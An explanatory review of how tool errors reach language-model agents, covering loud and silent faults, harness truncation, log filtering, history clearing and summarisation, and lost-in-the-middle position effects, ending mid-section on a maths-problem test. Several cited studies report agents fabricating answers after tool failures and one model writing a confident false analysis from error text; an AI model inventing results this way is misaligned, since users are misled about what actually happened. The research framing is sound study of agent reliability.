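# Where error signals sit in a long context, and whether language-model agents notice them

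## How an error reaches a language-model agent, and what its position means

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next action. The tools might run shell commands, query a database or fetch a web page. Software called the harness runs the tools and assembles the context, which is the text the model reads before each output. Context length is measured in tokens, each roughly three-quarters of an English word, and a model's context window is the most tokens it can handle at once. Long runs fill the context mainly with tool output. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that tool results took up the largest share of the context in the real agent runs it examined.

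Tools fail during such runs, for example when a service times out, a file is missing, or a query returns half the rows. An agent that misses the failure will build on it, and the error's position in the text may affect whether the agent notices it. Language models use information at the start or end of a long input better than information in its middle, a finding researchers call "lost in the middle". An error message far back in an agent's history might therefore influence the agent less than the same message near the end. But an error far back has usually also occurred early in the task, and early errors can do damage for other reasons. Separating these effects starts with understanding how an error enters the text.

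### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop of Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. The harness first sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request. The model answers with either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final message. At each turn the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation. Codex preserves this prefix even when a user changes a setting partway through, by adding a new message at the end instead of editing an old one.

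Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, write the growth of such a context as a sum:

$$C_t = C_0 + \sum_{j<t}(o_j + r_j)$$

Here $C_t$ is the number of tokens the model reads at turn $t$, $C_0$ is the opening text, $o_j$ is what the model wrote at turn $j$, and $r_j$ is the tool result that followed. A result that arrives after turn 7 is the last term in the sum at turn 8. So an agent first reads a tool result at the end of the context, whether the agent is at step 3 or step 300.

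There are small exceptions. If the model requests several calls at once, the results arrive together, and an error may come before other results. A harness may also shorten a result before the model reads it, or later compact the history by deleting part of it or replacing part of it with a summary.

### Loud and silent faults

A loud fault comes with an error message, while a silent fault returns a normal-looking result that is wrong or empty. The invented run below has one of each. In it, a shop has asked an agent for the total of its March refunds.

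| Step | Tool call | Text that the harness appends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the folder `exports` | `refunds_feb.csv`, `refunds_mar.csv` |
| 2 | Read `refunds_march.csv` | Error: no such file |
| 3 | Read `refunds_mar.csv` | 200 rows, dated 1 to 19 March |
| 4 | Add up the amounts in those rows | 8,412.50 |
| 5 | Count the March refunds in the shop's database | 331 |
| 6 | Write the report | Saved |

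The fault at step 2 is loud. The model guessed a wrong file name, got an error message and corrected the name at step 3. The fault at step 3 is silent because the export stopped at row 200 and the result doesn't show the cut, though a careful reader might notice that the March data ends on the 19th. At step 5 the database count of 331 contradicts the 200 rows, and at step 6 the agent has to choose whether to report 8,412.50. Step 6 is therefore a decision step, a point where the error signal ought to change what the model does. An "error signal" here is any text that shows something is wrong, including both the message at step 2 and the figure 331, which is itself correct.

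*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses older terms from dependable computer engineering that help separate cause from effect. In these terms, the cut export is a fault (a candidate cause), the wrong total in the agent's working notes is an error (a deviation in state), and a report that gave 8,412.50 as the March total would be a failure (a breach of the task's requirements).

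Whether a fault is loud, meaning that the agent is told of an error, can depend on the harness as much as on the tool. In the message format for Claude models described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, each tool result carries the identifier of the call it answers, some content, and an optional flag, `is_error`, which the developer sets to true if the tool threw an error. A developer who omits the flag and passes on an empty string turns a loud fault into a silent one. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026) studied tool results that were always unusable and found no dishonest answers when the status was "error", but rates of up to 45.3% when it was "ok".

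### Step, relative position and distance

There are three ways to say where an error signal is. Its step in the task is the number of the turn at which it arrived, where a turn is one action by the model and its result. Its relative position is how far into the context it lies, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Its distance is the number of tokens between it and the decision step.

Suppose a fault occurs at step 5 of a 40-step task, and the decision it should change comes at the end. How far back the fault is in the context by then depends on how much text each step adds.

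| | 3,000 tokens a step | 500 tokens a step |
|---|---|---|
| Step of the fault | 5 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Place of the signal | token 15,000 | token 2,500 |
| Length of the context at the end | 120,000 | 20,000 |
| Relative position | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Distance | 105,000 | 17,500 |

The step and relative position are the same in both runs, but the distance differs by a factor of six. If every step adds $g$ tokens, a signal from step $k$ has a relative position of $k/n$ at step $n$ and a distance of $(n-k)g$ tokens. Only the distance depends on $g$, so a study that records just the step or just the relative position would not distinguish these two runs.

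A signal's relative position also changes as the context grows. In the run with 3,000 tokens a step, the signal is at 1.0 when it arrives, 0.5 after step 10, 0.25 after step 20 and 0.125 after step 40. Every early error therefore spends part of the run in the middle of the context.

The example leaves out the opening text, $C_0$. If both runs began with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, their relative positions would no longer match, at about 0.19 and 0.42, even though the fault is the same. The distances would stay at 105,000 and 17,500. A single long tool result can change both measures. If a tool returned an extra 30,000 tokens at step 6 of the smaller run, again without $C_0$, the distance would rise from 17,500 to 47,500 and the relative position would fall to 0.05.

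Real coding agents look more like the smaller run. Kumar and Pandey measured 600 published runs from two harnesses and two open-weight models. The median tool result was 118 to 286 tokens, depending on the combination of harness and model. The 90th percentile was between 749 and 1,258 tokens, and the largest results were between 12,854 and 33,494. Their averages work out at roughly 450 tokens of tool output a turn. Tool output made up 66–74% of the growth in context, so the context grew by over 600 tokens a turn. The median run had 60 to 134 turns, and the combination with the longest runs had the smallest results. The published collection leaves out runs that hit their step limit, so the true spread may be wider. Agents that read whole web pages or long database replies could easily reach 3,000 tokens a step.

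Wang and colleagues point out another drawback of counting steps. Repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so the length of a run is partly a result of its errors.

### When an error signal is buried

A new result arrives at the end of the context, so burial cannot explain why an agent overlooks a short error message or a short wrong value on first reading. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) uses the term "silent ingestion" for cases in which an agent accepts faulty data on first contact, without retrying or remarking on it. This can happen even when the data is almost at the end of the context. A signal can be buried by the time the agent needs it only if it lies inside a long result, the agent passed over it and it matters again later, or it looked normal until later evidence contradicted it.

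An error signal near the start of a long tool result is far from the model's next action as soon as it arrives. If a build log runs to 30,000 tokens and the one failing line is near the top, almost 30,000 tokens separate that line from the next action, even though the log is the newest thing in the context. *LongFuncEval* (2025), a benchmark for tool use with long inputs, defines position in this sense, as the index of the needed record within the tool's response. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) reported that, with responses of 80,000 tokens, accuracy varied with the record's position by between 5% and 75%, depending on the model. That test used models that are now old, and it asked for a record that answered a question, which is easier to look for than a sign that something has gone wrong. Such long results are also uncommon in coding agents, since the large logs in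 Kumar and Pandey's sample were at about the 99th percentile of tool results.

An agent may also read a signal, do nothing about it, and need it later. For example, a warning at step 4 that the disk is nearly full doesn't matter while the agent is reading files, but it does when the agent attempts a large write at step 35. He and colleagues point out, in work on compressing agent histories, that information with little effect on the current action may become decisive several steps later, so judging its importance only once is unreliable. Some overlooked errors never matter, though. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) examined 50 failed runs. Of the 331 errors that had not decided the outcome, 22 were never repaired and did no harm. In one example, an agent counted four search results as two, but no later choice depended on the count. Such an error has no decision step, so its distance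 from one can't be measured.

The remaining case is a result that looks normal until something contradicts it. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that ran a command at step 2 to move into a project folder. The command failed and printed nothing. A successful move also prints nothing, so the agent carried on and built an entire website in the wrong place. At step 23 it tried to register its files with Git, the version-control program, and got the message that it was not in a Git repository. The agent could hardly miss that message, which was explicit, short and at the very end of the context. But to understand it, the agent needed the command from step 2, which was 21 steps back, so if position does harm here, it does so by making the error harder to diagnose.

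Long delays like this are common. Among 1,184 failed runs of coding agents, Zhao and colleagues found that the median decisive error came at step 7 and the median first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. Most of the decisive errors were the agents' own mistakes rather than tool faults. The gap is measured in steps, and nine steps come to 4,500 tokens in the smaller run above and 27,000 in the larger.

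An experiment that inserts an error message immediately before the model's next action cannot test whether later text makes the error harder to notice. The distance between the error and the action is close to zero at both step 5 and step 35, so any difference in noticing comes from the step, the length of the preceding text or the state of the task.

### Noticing, acting and recovering

An agent notices an error signal if it shows, in words or by a fitting change of action, that it treats the signal as a problem. It acts on the signal if it makes such a change. It recovers if it removes the effect of the fault or, where that is impossible, stops and reports the fault. In the refund example, an agent that writes "331 refunds, but only 200 rows" has noticed the signal. If it then queries the database for the amounts, it has acted. It has recovered if it reports the right total, or reports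 that the total covers refunds only up to 19 March because no other data exist.

Wang and colleagues sort evidence against an agent's mistaken belief into four groups: evidence an agent used, evidence an agent acknowledged but didn't act on, evidence that was in an agent's input but that no agent mentioned, and evidence no agent saw. If position affects attention, the effect should show up mostly as evidence that was in the input but went unmentioned. Evidence that no agent saw suggests a problem with the harness or with how agents share information.

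Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, scored noticing, replanning and recovery separately in 1,920 trials with six models. A second model judged noticing by reading one tool call, its result and the agent's next words, without knowing whether a fault was present. An agent counted as replanning if its next action differed from the one that had failed, and as recovering if its run ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Models that reason at length before answering noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their counterparts that don't, replanned 10.4 points more often and recovered about equally often.

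Both earlier measures can misclassify agents. An agent that noticed a problem but wrote nothing about it counts as a miss. An agent that overlooked a wrong value and went on to the next item of its plan counts as having replanned, so a change of action is good evidence of noticing only if it fits the fault. Kraishan's agents also reported problems in 26.8% of fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded, so a raw rate of noticing means little without that baseline.

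A warning also does not guarantee a repair. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested software that detects silent tool failures and alerts the agent. Alerts that listed the tools available for recovery raised task completion, but the same alerts without the list did no better than no monitor.

Most benchmarks record only whether the task succeeded at the end, which does not measure any of the stages separately. A run can succeed even though the agent noticed nothing, because the error was harmless. In Kraishan's trials, wrong values barely changed the final state of the environment. A wrong value that an agent only reads changes what it tells the user, and a score based on files and records misses that. A run can also fail even though the agent did everything right, for instance when the data are unavailable. Kaynar and colleagues therefore separate honest failures (37.1% of their faulted runs) from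 runs that ended in a made-up answer (17.3%), which a pass-or-fail score would count alike.

Failed runs also contain many successful repairs. Agents later fixed 205 of the 331 errors that Qi and colleagues traced, but those runs still failed. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Outcomes also vary by chance. In Kraishan's trials, two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. If placing an error deeper in the context lowered an agent's recovery rate by a few points, it would take a great many runs to see the drop in final outcomes. A score taken at the decision step is more likely to show it.

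## Errors cut out or summarised away before the model reads them

Software between the tool and the model can keep an error signal out of the context by replacing a specific error with a vague one, cutting off the part of a result that contains it, or filtering it out of a log. Even after the model has read the signal, the harness may clear the result or summarise it. An agent that misses an error for one of these reasons can look inattentive even though the signal was missing from its context.

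### Errors that lose their cause on the way

Programs often wrap another program's error in one of their own before passing it on. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a continuously running personal-assistant agent. In one, an evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", a generic code for a bad reply from another server. The digest failed because the system had stopped calling its main model provider and daytime jobs had used up the fallback provider's free quota. The fallback provider's response included the quota error, but an adapter wrapped the response in a 502, a proxy never read the 502's body, and the client kept only the code and its standard phrase.

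Wu calls this dilution. An agent reading the message at the end of its context would still know that something had failed. Without knowing the cause, though, it couldn't tell whether to retry, because a retry makes sense after a brief outage but is useless until a quota resets.

Other errors in the same system disappeared or ended up among the data. One checking program counted failed checks but ignored crashed ones, so it reported that all was well. A logging function wrote error messages into the same stream as data, which put the text of an HTTP 400 error into a cache of research signals. A model assigned to find trends in that cache read the error text there and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models), which the system sent to the user. Wu studied a single system and included only failures that had gone unseen for a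 time, so the cases can't show how often errors get lost this way.

### Cutting a long result to a budget

Many harnesses limit how much of a tool result the model receives. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured what such a limit removed in an agent that diagnoses faults from recordings of Linux system activity. Their harness converted each result to JSON, a text format that lists named fields, and cut off anything past the limit. Over 720 runs it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results (34%), and every cut result became invalid JSON. The fields always came in the same order, so whether a field survived depended on its position. Among the cut results, one field reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in 4.7%. The largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the context window.

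The transcripts held both the full results and the text the model had received, so the researchers could replay 864 recorded results from 31 runs through the original cut and through a repaired one that respects the structure of the data. The original cut broke every result that was over the budget, and the repaired cut broke none. Only 2.5% of calls were affected, so a developer who checked a handful would probably see nothing wrong. Most of the affected calls were to tools that list things. The cut broke half of the process listings but only 1% of the small summaries.

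One listing came from a real deployment of 21 containers (isolated packages of running software), in which one service was short of processor time. It was 33,370 characters long, 5.6 times the budget, so only the first 6,000 or so characters survived, or 18%. These included 30 of the 118 records in an early list but none of the 128 records in a late list, which held the evidence of the fault. However good the model is, it can't notice evidence that was cut, which makes this a different problem from the reduced attention a model may give to the middle of a long context.

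A limit of 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,500 tokens, would cut fewer than one in ten of the tool results in the coding runs that Kumar and Pandey measured. SWE-agent, one of their two harnesses, has a much higher limit of 100,000 characters.

An agent can still answer correctly after relevant text has been cut. Sehgal and colleagues deliberately restored the defect and compared 15 runs in each condition on faults whose culprit had started during the recording. The agent named the culprit in 14 of 15 runs with the repaired cut and in all 15 with the defective one. When they also reversed the order of the fields, so that the cut removed the culprit from every listing, the agent still succeeded in all 15 runs, contrary to their prediction. The culprit was the busiest process and appeared at the top of other tables. The agent did need more tool calls, with a median of 76 instead of 53.

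The agent had no such workaround on the real deployment, where the slow service did not stand out. It found the service in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired cut and in 0 of 5 with the defective one. If the cut made no difference, all three successes would still fall on the repaired side by chance about one time in eight, and the researchers treat the effect on accuracy as unproven.

Other frameworks also cut by position. Of seven the researchers examined, LangChain's core library keeps the first 500 characters of a tool's output, and smolagents removes the middle of any result over 20,000 characters. One framework could therefore keep an error line that another cuts, depending on where the line appears in the output.

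An agent can ask again if it can tell that something is missing. Kumar and Pandey searched 56,164 tool results for the markers that harnesses leave where they cut text, and found 518. In 468 cases the marker came with advice, such as narrowing the search with `grep -n`, a command that finds matching lines. The agent's next action narrowed the query in 76.9% of those cases, compared with 44.0% of the 50 cases where the marker came without advice. No agent repeated the same command, and the run ended right after only one of the 468 cuts with advice.

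These figures suggest that advice helps, but the markers weren't assigned at random, so the two groups may also differ in harness, model or task. A narrower query also doesn't prove that the agent found the missing line. Invalid JSON is a poor marker by comparison, because an agent may infer from it that text is missing, but not how much or how to get it.

### Filtering a log

Build and test logs are often too long for any model to read whole, so harnesses reduce them first. *LogDx-CI* (Oin, 2026) compared 11 ways of doing this on 35 real failure logs from GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically. The median log had about 5,000 lines and the longest over 200,000. Three models each diagnosed the failure from the reduced log in one call. A fixed program scored each diagnosis on whether it identified the right kind of failure, named the relevant files and tests,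 and gave valid quotations, with penalties for confident mistakes. In a further test, a model could also search the original log with four tools over at most five turns.

| What the model received | Score, one call | Score, with follow-up tools | Tool calls per log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results, or the last 200 lines if the search returned over 120,000 tokens | 0.666 | 0.735 | 1.00 |
| Summary by a small model (gpt-5-mini) | 0.664 | 0.749 | 0.37 |
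| Search results for failure patterns | 0.639 | 0.722 | 1.20 |
| Last 200 lines | 0.614 | 0.710 | 0.69 |
| Whole log | 0.353 | 0.688 | 1.68 |
| Output of a compression tool (RTK in log mode) | 0.249 | 0.689 | 2.60 |

Keeping only the last 200 lines of a log worked nearly as well as searching it and used about a fourteenth of the tokens, presumably because many builds stop soon after the error. Searching can return too much text, because in some logs the words "error" and "failed" appear throughout the ordinary progress messages. A search for them returned 161,000 tokens from one log and 359,000 from another. Two of the models could not handle inputs that long and gave no diagnosis. Giving the models the whole log had the same drawback.

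The compression tool did the most damage. It cut each log to about 810 tokens, and the models gave a confidently wrong diagnosis in 13.3% of cases, compared with none when they had the whole log. Models given too much text tended to give up, but those given a short, tidy and incomplete log could misdiagnose the error with no sign of a problem.

Oin warns that scores could move by 0.05 with more logs, so the order of the top four is uncertain. The gaps between those four and both the whole log and the compression tool are much larger than 0.05. An AI model drafted the reference answers, and only Oin checked them.

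Follow-up tools nearly closed those gaps, shrinking the difference between best and worst from 0.42 to 0.06. Agents with poor starting text made up for it by searching more. But these agents knew that the build had failed, and their task was to find out why. An agent that runs a test suite as part of another task, and receives a shortened log that omits the one failure, has no reason to search further.

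### Clearing old results

Harnesses also remove results that the model has already read, to save space. *Inside the Scaffold*, a 2026 study of coding agents' source code, found that SWE-agent can keep only the first tool result and the last few. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes a setting in OpenAI's Assistants interface that drops messages from the middle of a conversation to fit a token budget. Under rules like these, the harness deletes an early error once it moves into the middle of the history, rather than leaving it there but harder to find.

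In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) tested how much such deletion matters by running two coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with hidden tests. They compared 42 ways of deleting parts of the history, for 9,400 runs in all. They deleted 25% to 100% of the model's reasoning, the tool output, or whole turns including the tool calls, removing either entire pieces or random tokens within each piece. Half of the configurations deleted text only once it was two turns old. The other half deleted it before the model's next call, so the agent never saw the original. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 100.

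| Deleted from the history | Mini-SWE-agent, two turns later | Mini-SWE-agent, at once | Trae agent, two turns later | Trae agent, at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (mean of five runs) | 72.6 | 72.6 | 74.6 | 74.6 |
| All reasoning | 74 | 75 | 72 | 77 |
| Half of the tool outputs, each one whole | 73 | 72 | 72 | 73 |
| A random half of the tokens in every tool output | 69 | 65 | 70 | 29 |
| All tool output | 69 | 14 | 70 | 0 |
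| Everything, including the tool calls | 59 | 2 | 43 | 0 |

Timing mattered most. With the two-turn delay, only 5 of 42 comparisons showed a significant loss of solved tasks, compared with 19 of 42 without it. After reading a result twice, a model has usually extracted the information required for the moment.

The agents made up for much of the later loss by working longer. When the harness deleted all tool output after two turns, the median run grew by 19% for Mini-SWE-agent and 73% for Trae agent. The share of file reads that repeated an earlier read rose to 1.6 and 4.6 times its normal level. Agents went back for deleted output between 1.5 and 5 times as often as for output that was still there, so they were mostly recovering what they had lost. In runs without deletion, the median gap between a read and its repeat was 6 turns for one agent and 12 for the other, well beyond the two turns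 the harness kept.

An agent can usually read a file again, but it can't always reproduce an error, since a timeout may not recur and repeating a command that half succeeded may make things worse. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues' reassuring result for delayed deletion may not hold for error messages, because they report on tool output as a whole, most of which had no error in it. They also used only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

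Deletion can create a false error signal. When the harness removed random tokens at once, Trae agent sometimes mistook the remaining text for damaged files and tried to repair them. When half the tokens were missing from each output, 67 of its 100 runs got stuck repeating one call, compared with 8 when the harness removed half of the outputs entirely and left a note in their place.

Clearing results every few turns doesn't save money if the provider charges less for text it has already processed. Each deletion changes the old prompt, and the provider then charges full price for everything after the change. With this pricing, none of the 42 delayed evaluations cost less than leaving the history alone. Harness developers therefore have a reason to wait and then compress a lot of history at once.

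### Summarising the history

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that seven compact the conversation history when it reaches a set length. Claude Code has a model summarise the conversation once the context is within 13,000 tokens of its limit. Hermes keeps the first three messages and the most recent stretch, and limits the summary of the rest to 12,000 tokens or 5% of the context window, whichever is smaller. With a 200,000-token window, that is at most 10,000 tokens. Mistral Vibe puts the user's earlier messages back next to the summary, so a user's report of an error would survive word for word, but an error from a tool would survive only if the summary mentioned it.

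Whether a summary mentions an error depends on what the summarising model treats as important. According to *You don't need long context* (2026), models tend to give equal weight to all the facts in a history and too much weight to repeated parts, whether or not those parts matter for what comes next. That would make a summary more likely to omit a warning that appeared once than a test log that appeared thirty times.

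A summary can also lose a detail that matters only later. *Slipstream* (2026) gives an example from a real coding run, in which the agent had finished editing one file and was supposed to leave a second file alone. After its context was summarised, the agent removed a function everywhere. The bad summary itself caused no error message, so the first signs of trouble were broken code and failed tests. A faulty summary is also hard to diagnose, because it has replaced the text an agent would need to do so.

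*CompAct-Bench* (2026) sorts the errors behind failed runs after compaction into six kinds, including omitting critical facts, distorting facts and losing progress. Some developers expect such errors. Codex warns users that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate. Gemini CLI makes an extra model call to check its own summary, and is the only agent in the *Inside the Scaffold* study that does so.

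Summaries can also help, depending on the task. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression*, tested simple ways of shortening an agent's history on two benchmarks with the same model. On PinchBench, a mix of office, research and coding tasks, the agent scored 72.6 with its full history, 78.0 with only the most recent turns and 81.4 with periodic summaries. On Odysseys, which consists of long tasks across several live websites, the average score fell from 31.0 with the full history to 25.8 with recent turns and 26.4 with summaries. Agents with shortened histories also needed more steps on Odysseys, possibly because its tasks depend more on details from pages visited long before, such as a price or a date.

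The researchers' own method keeps the exact value of any field that a later step depends on, and it scored highest overall on both benchmarks. It also drops failed branches once a retry has succeeded. This is reasonable if the failure had no lasting effects, but a record of a half-completed payment, for example, would still matter after a second payment went through.

### Whether failed attempts should stay in the context

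Developers disagree about whether to remove failures on purpose. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), some practitioners keep failed actions in the context so that the model sees the evidence and stops repeating them, which also leaves the old prompt intact for reuse. Others clear old results to save tokens. The makers of Manus, a general-purpose agent, favour keeping failures. *Key Challenges in Context Management* quotes their reasoning: "Erasing failure removes evidence. And without evidence, the model can't adapt." The same guide describes the opposite worry, context poisoning, in which a mistake enters the context and the agent treats it as true from then on.

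Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured directly whether a recorded failure discourages a repeat. For a failed call $a$ with error message $o$ in a context $C$, Gumaan defines the corrective gain as

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o))$$

where $\pi(a \mid C)$ is the probability that the model writes the call, and $C \oplus (a, o)$ is the same context with the failed call and its error added. If the error message works as intended, the call becomes less likely and $G$ is positive. It was negative in all six models that Gumaan tested. Among four candidate actions, the share of probability on the failed call rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it.

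To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that gave no outcome. Most of the effect remained, and the presence of the call's text alone accounted for 83% of it. Language models tend to copy text already in their context, and here that tendency outweighed the error message.

Deleting the failed attempt led to the most repeats of any method Gumaan tried, with 2.6 times as many exact repeats as leaving it in. These models always produced their most likely output, so restoring the context from before the failure led them to make the same call again. Replacing the failed call with a short, harness-generated description of the failure removed 76% of the effect and all of the exact repeats. An instruction not to repeat the call did not help.

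The models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than those behind commercial agents, and the copying effect was weaker in the larger ones. Gumaan's results therefore provide little evidence of how strongly a large model would repeat itself. But they show that the text of a failed call and the information that it failed can have opposite effects, and that a harness can separate the text from the information.

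Work on larger systems gives some support for clearing failed attempts from the context. According to Gumaan, Yang (2026) fitted a model of repeated attempts to results on SWE-bench Verified and estimated that the error rate with a failed attempt still in the context is 7.1 times the rate with a clean context. Yang recommends clearing the context before a retry. But the estimate comes from a fitted model, and attempts that follow a failure are more likely to be on hard tasks, which may explain part of the ratio.

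In a controlled comparison, *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found mild evidence to the contrary. They took 181 failed attempts by gpt-5.4-mini to repair real bugs in Python programs, restored the original files and retried each one five times. One retry had no record of the failure. The others had a shortened transcript of the failed attempt, a lesson the model had written from it, an automatic digest of the test failures, or both the lesson and the digest.

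The plain retry fixed 29.8% of the bugs. Each kind of record added between 5.5 and 9.9 percentage points, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The written lesson did no better than the transcript, despite requiring an extra model call. The results rule out a large harm from keeping a record of the failure, but they don't show whether there is a modest benefit or none.

Unlike Gumaan's models, this one sampled its answers at random, so a clean retry could take a different path. That would explain why clearing the context worked well enough here but badly for Gumaan's models. Retries with the earlier test output in context broke other tests more often, which suggests that some agents focused on the visible failure and neglected the rest of the program.

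A record of a failure helps only if the agent draws the right conclusion from it. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents that operate a graphical interface retried puzzles they had failed, with the history cleared, kept or rewritten as a structured account. Completion did not differ between the three conditions. In all 24 accounts the paper examined, the agents blamed their execution or what they had been able to see. They planned to resume or retest the failed plan in 15 accounts and proposed a different plan in none of the 24. An agent that misreads its failure carries the mistake into its next attempt, so an account written by the harness from the tool's output is safer than one written by the agent.

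## How position and length change what current models find

If an error signal gets through the harness intact, the model still has to use it. Since 2023, researchers have tested how well models use information at different depths in a long input. Nearly all of these tests give the model one long prompt and one question about it. They can show whether a model can find something in a long text when asked, but an agent also has to realise, without being asked, that there is an error to find.

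### The 2023 finding

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The questions were 2,655 real Google searches, and each passage had at most 100 tokens. A search system picked the other passages for their relevance to the question. The researchers moved the passage with the answer up and down the list. They tested two open models, MPT-30B-Instruct and LongChat-13B, and two commercial ones, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3, as well as longer-context versions of the commercial models.

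Accuracy was highest when the passage containing the answer came first or last, and lower when it came in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20% depending on the position. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, the model did worse than the 56.1% it scored with no passages. Given only the right passage, it scored 88.3%. The versions with longer windows did no better on the same inputs. These inputs were short by today's standards. Twenty passages fit in GPT-3.5-Turbo's 4,000-token window, which a coding agent that adds 600 tokens a turn would exceed on its seventh turn.

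In a second task, the models had to find a random identifier in a list of up to 300 pairs and return its partner. Both Claude models were almost perfect, but the longer-window GPT-3.5-Turbo was right only 45.6% of the time when the pair was in the worst position. When the identifier came before the list as well as after it, the same model got every answer right. Repeating the question this way barely helped in the Wikipedia task. An agent usually faces the harder case, where the request comes only after the text, because it reads a tool result before it knows what it will need from it.

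Later tests found patterns other than the U-shaped curve. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, placed the target at six evenly spaced depths. Models generally did best when the target was near the end, and on long inputs they often did better when it was in the middle than at the start. Liu and colleagues had already seen a version of this in the smallest Llama-2 model, which favoured only the end. This matters for early errors. In the first section's example, a fault from step 5 of 40 is at a relative position of 0.125. On a U-shaped curve, being near the start would help somewhat, but under the pattern in *HELMET* the fault would be in one of the worst places.

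Some tasks require combining several pieces of information. In *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and two 7-billion-parameter models, all now old, on questions that required two to four passages out of 20. The models generally answered better when the needed passages were next to each other than when other passages separated them. An agent diagnosing an old mistake, such as building a website in the wrong folder, also has to connect separate pieces of information.

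Training can reduce models' weakness in the middle of long inputs. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that largely overcame it after training on questions whose answers could lie anywhere in the input. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that a base model from the Hunyuan family was weakest at depths of 30–80% in inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, and that more training on long texts reduced the problem.

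*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) argues against deleting the middle of a history, which some developers have taken the U-shaped curve to justify. The paper argues that a model may still be using text it has difficulty with, and that deleting the middle removes the answer whenever the answer is there. The same objection applies to harnesses that drop the middle of a conversation to save space.

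### Long-context scores in 2026

In the simplest long-context test, needle in a haystack, a tester hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. Recent models score almost perfectly on it, so laboratories now publish harder tests. In MRCR v2, the model reads a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, then must reproduce one particular reply. Laboratories usually quote scores for the version with eight identical requests.

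Scores on it rose quickly during 2026. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, which relays Anthropic's figures, reports that with one million tokens of input, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3%, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.9%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on inputs of 512,000 to one million, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% and 96.3%. OpenAI has since released a successor, described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

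Google reports a similar score on GraphWalks, a test in which the model reads a long list of connections and traces them outward from a starting point. Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, scored 95.2% on inputs of 256,000 to one million tokens, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*.

These scores are averages over a range of lengths, with no breakdown by position, but a very high average leaves little room for a weak spot. Suppose the requested replies were spread evenly through the input, and all the points that GPT-6 Astra lost on the longest inputs came from the middle third. It would still score about 89% there. On the same assumptions, GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged 73.8%, would score about 21% there. So a strong position effect on this task is nearly impossible for the best model, but its predecessor could have had one.

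The figures for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Opus 4.6 all come from their developers. Mai and Attia (2025) introduced *HELM Long Context*, a public Stanford leaderboard, because developers had published results on different benchmarks and nobody had compared recent models thoroughly. It uses five tasks, including the original MRCR, with inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Some developers publish no long-context benchmark results for their main products. In May 2026, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, checked the official documents for four flagship models from Chinese companies. The main results tables contained none of the 28 possible entries for seven families of long-context benchmarks, but 20 of 28 for seven agent and coding benchmarks. Agent benchmarks involve long histories, but a developer can't tell from a low score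 whether the model missed something or where the missed item was.

### A maths problem among other maths problems

Zhang and colleagues then ran their own test on nine models from five Chinese developers, including those four flagships. They took grade-school maths problems, on which the models scored at least 90% at short length, and embedded one problem at a time in filler text, for a total length of about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. The problem came either in the middle of the filler or at the very end, just before the model's answer. They did not test the start, so the experiment can't show whether the curve is U-shaped. They tested each combination of model, length, filler and position on 50 problems.

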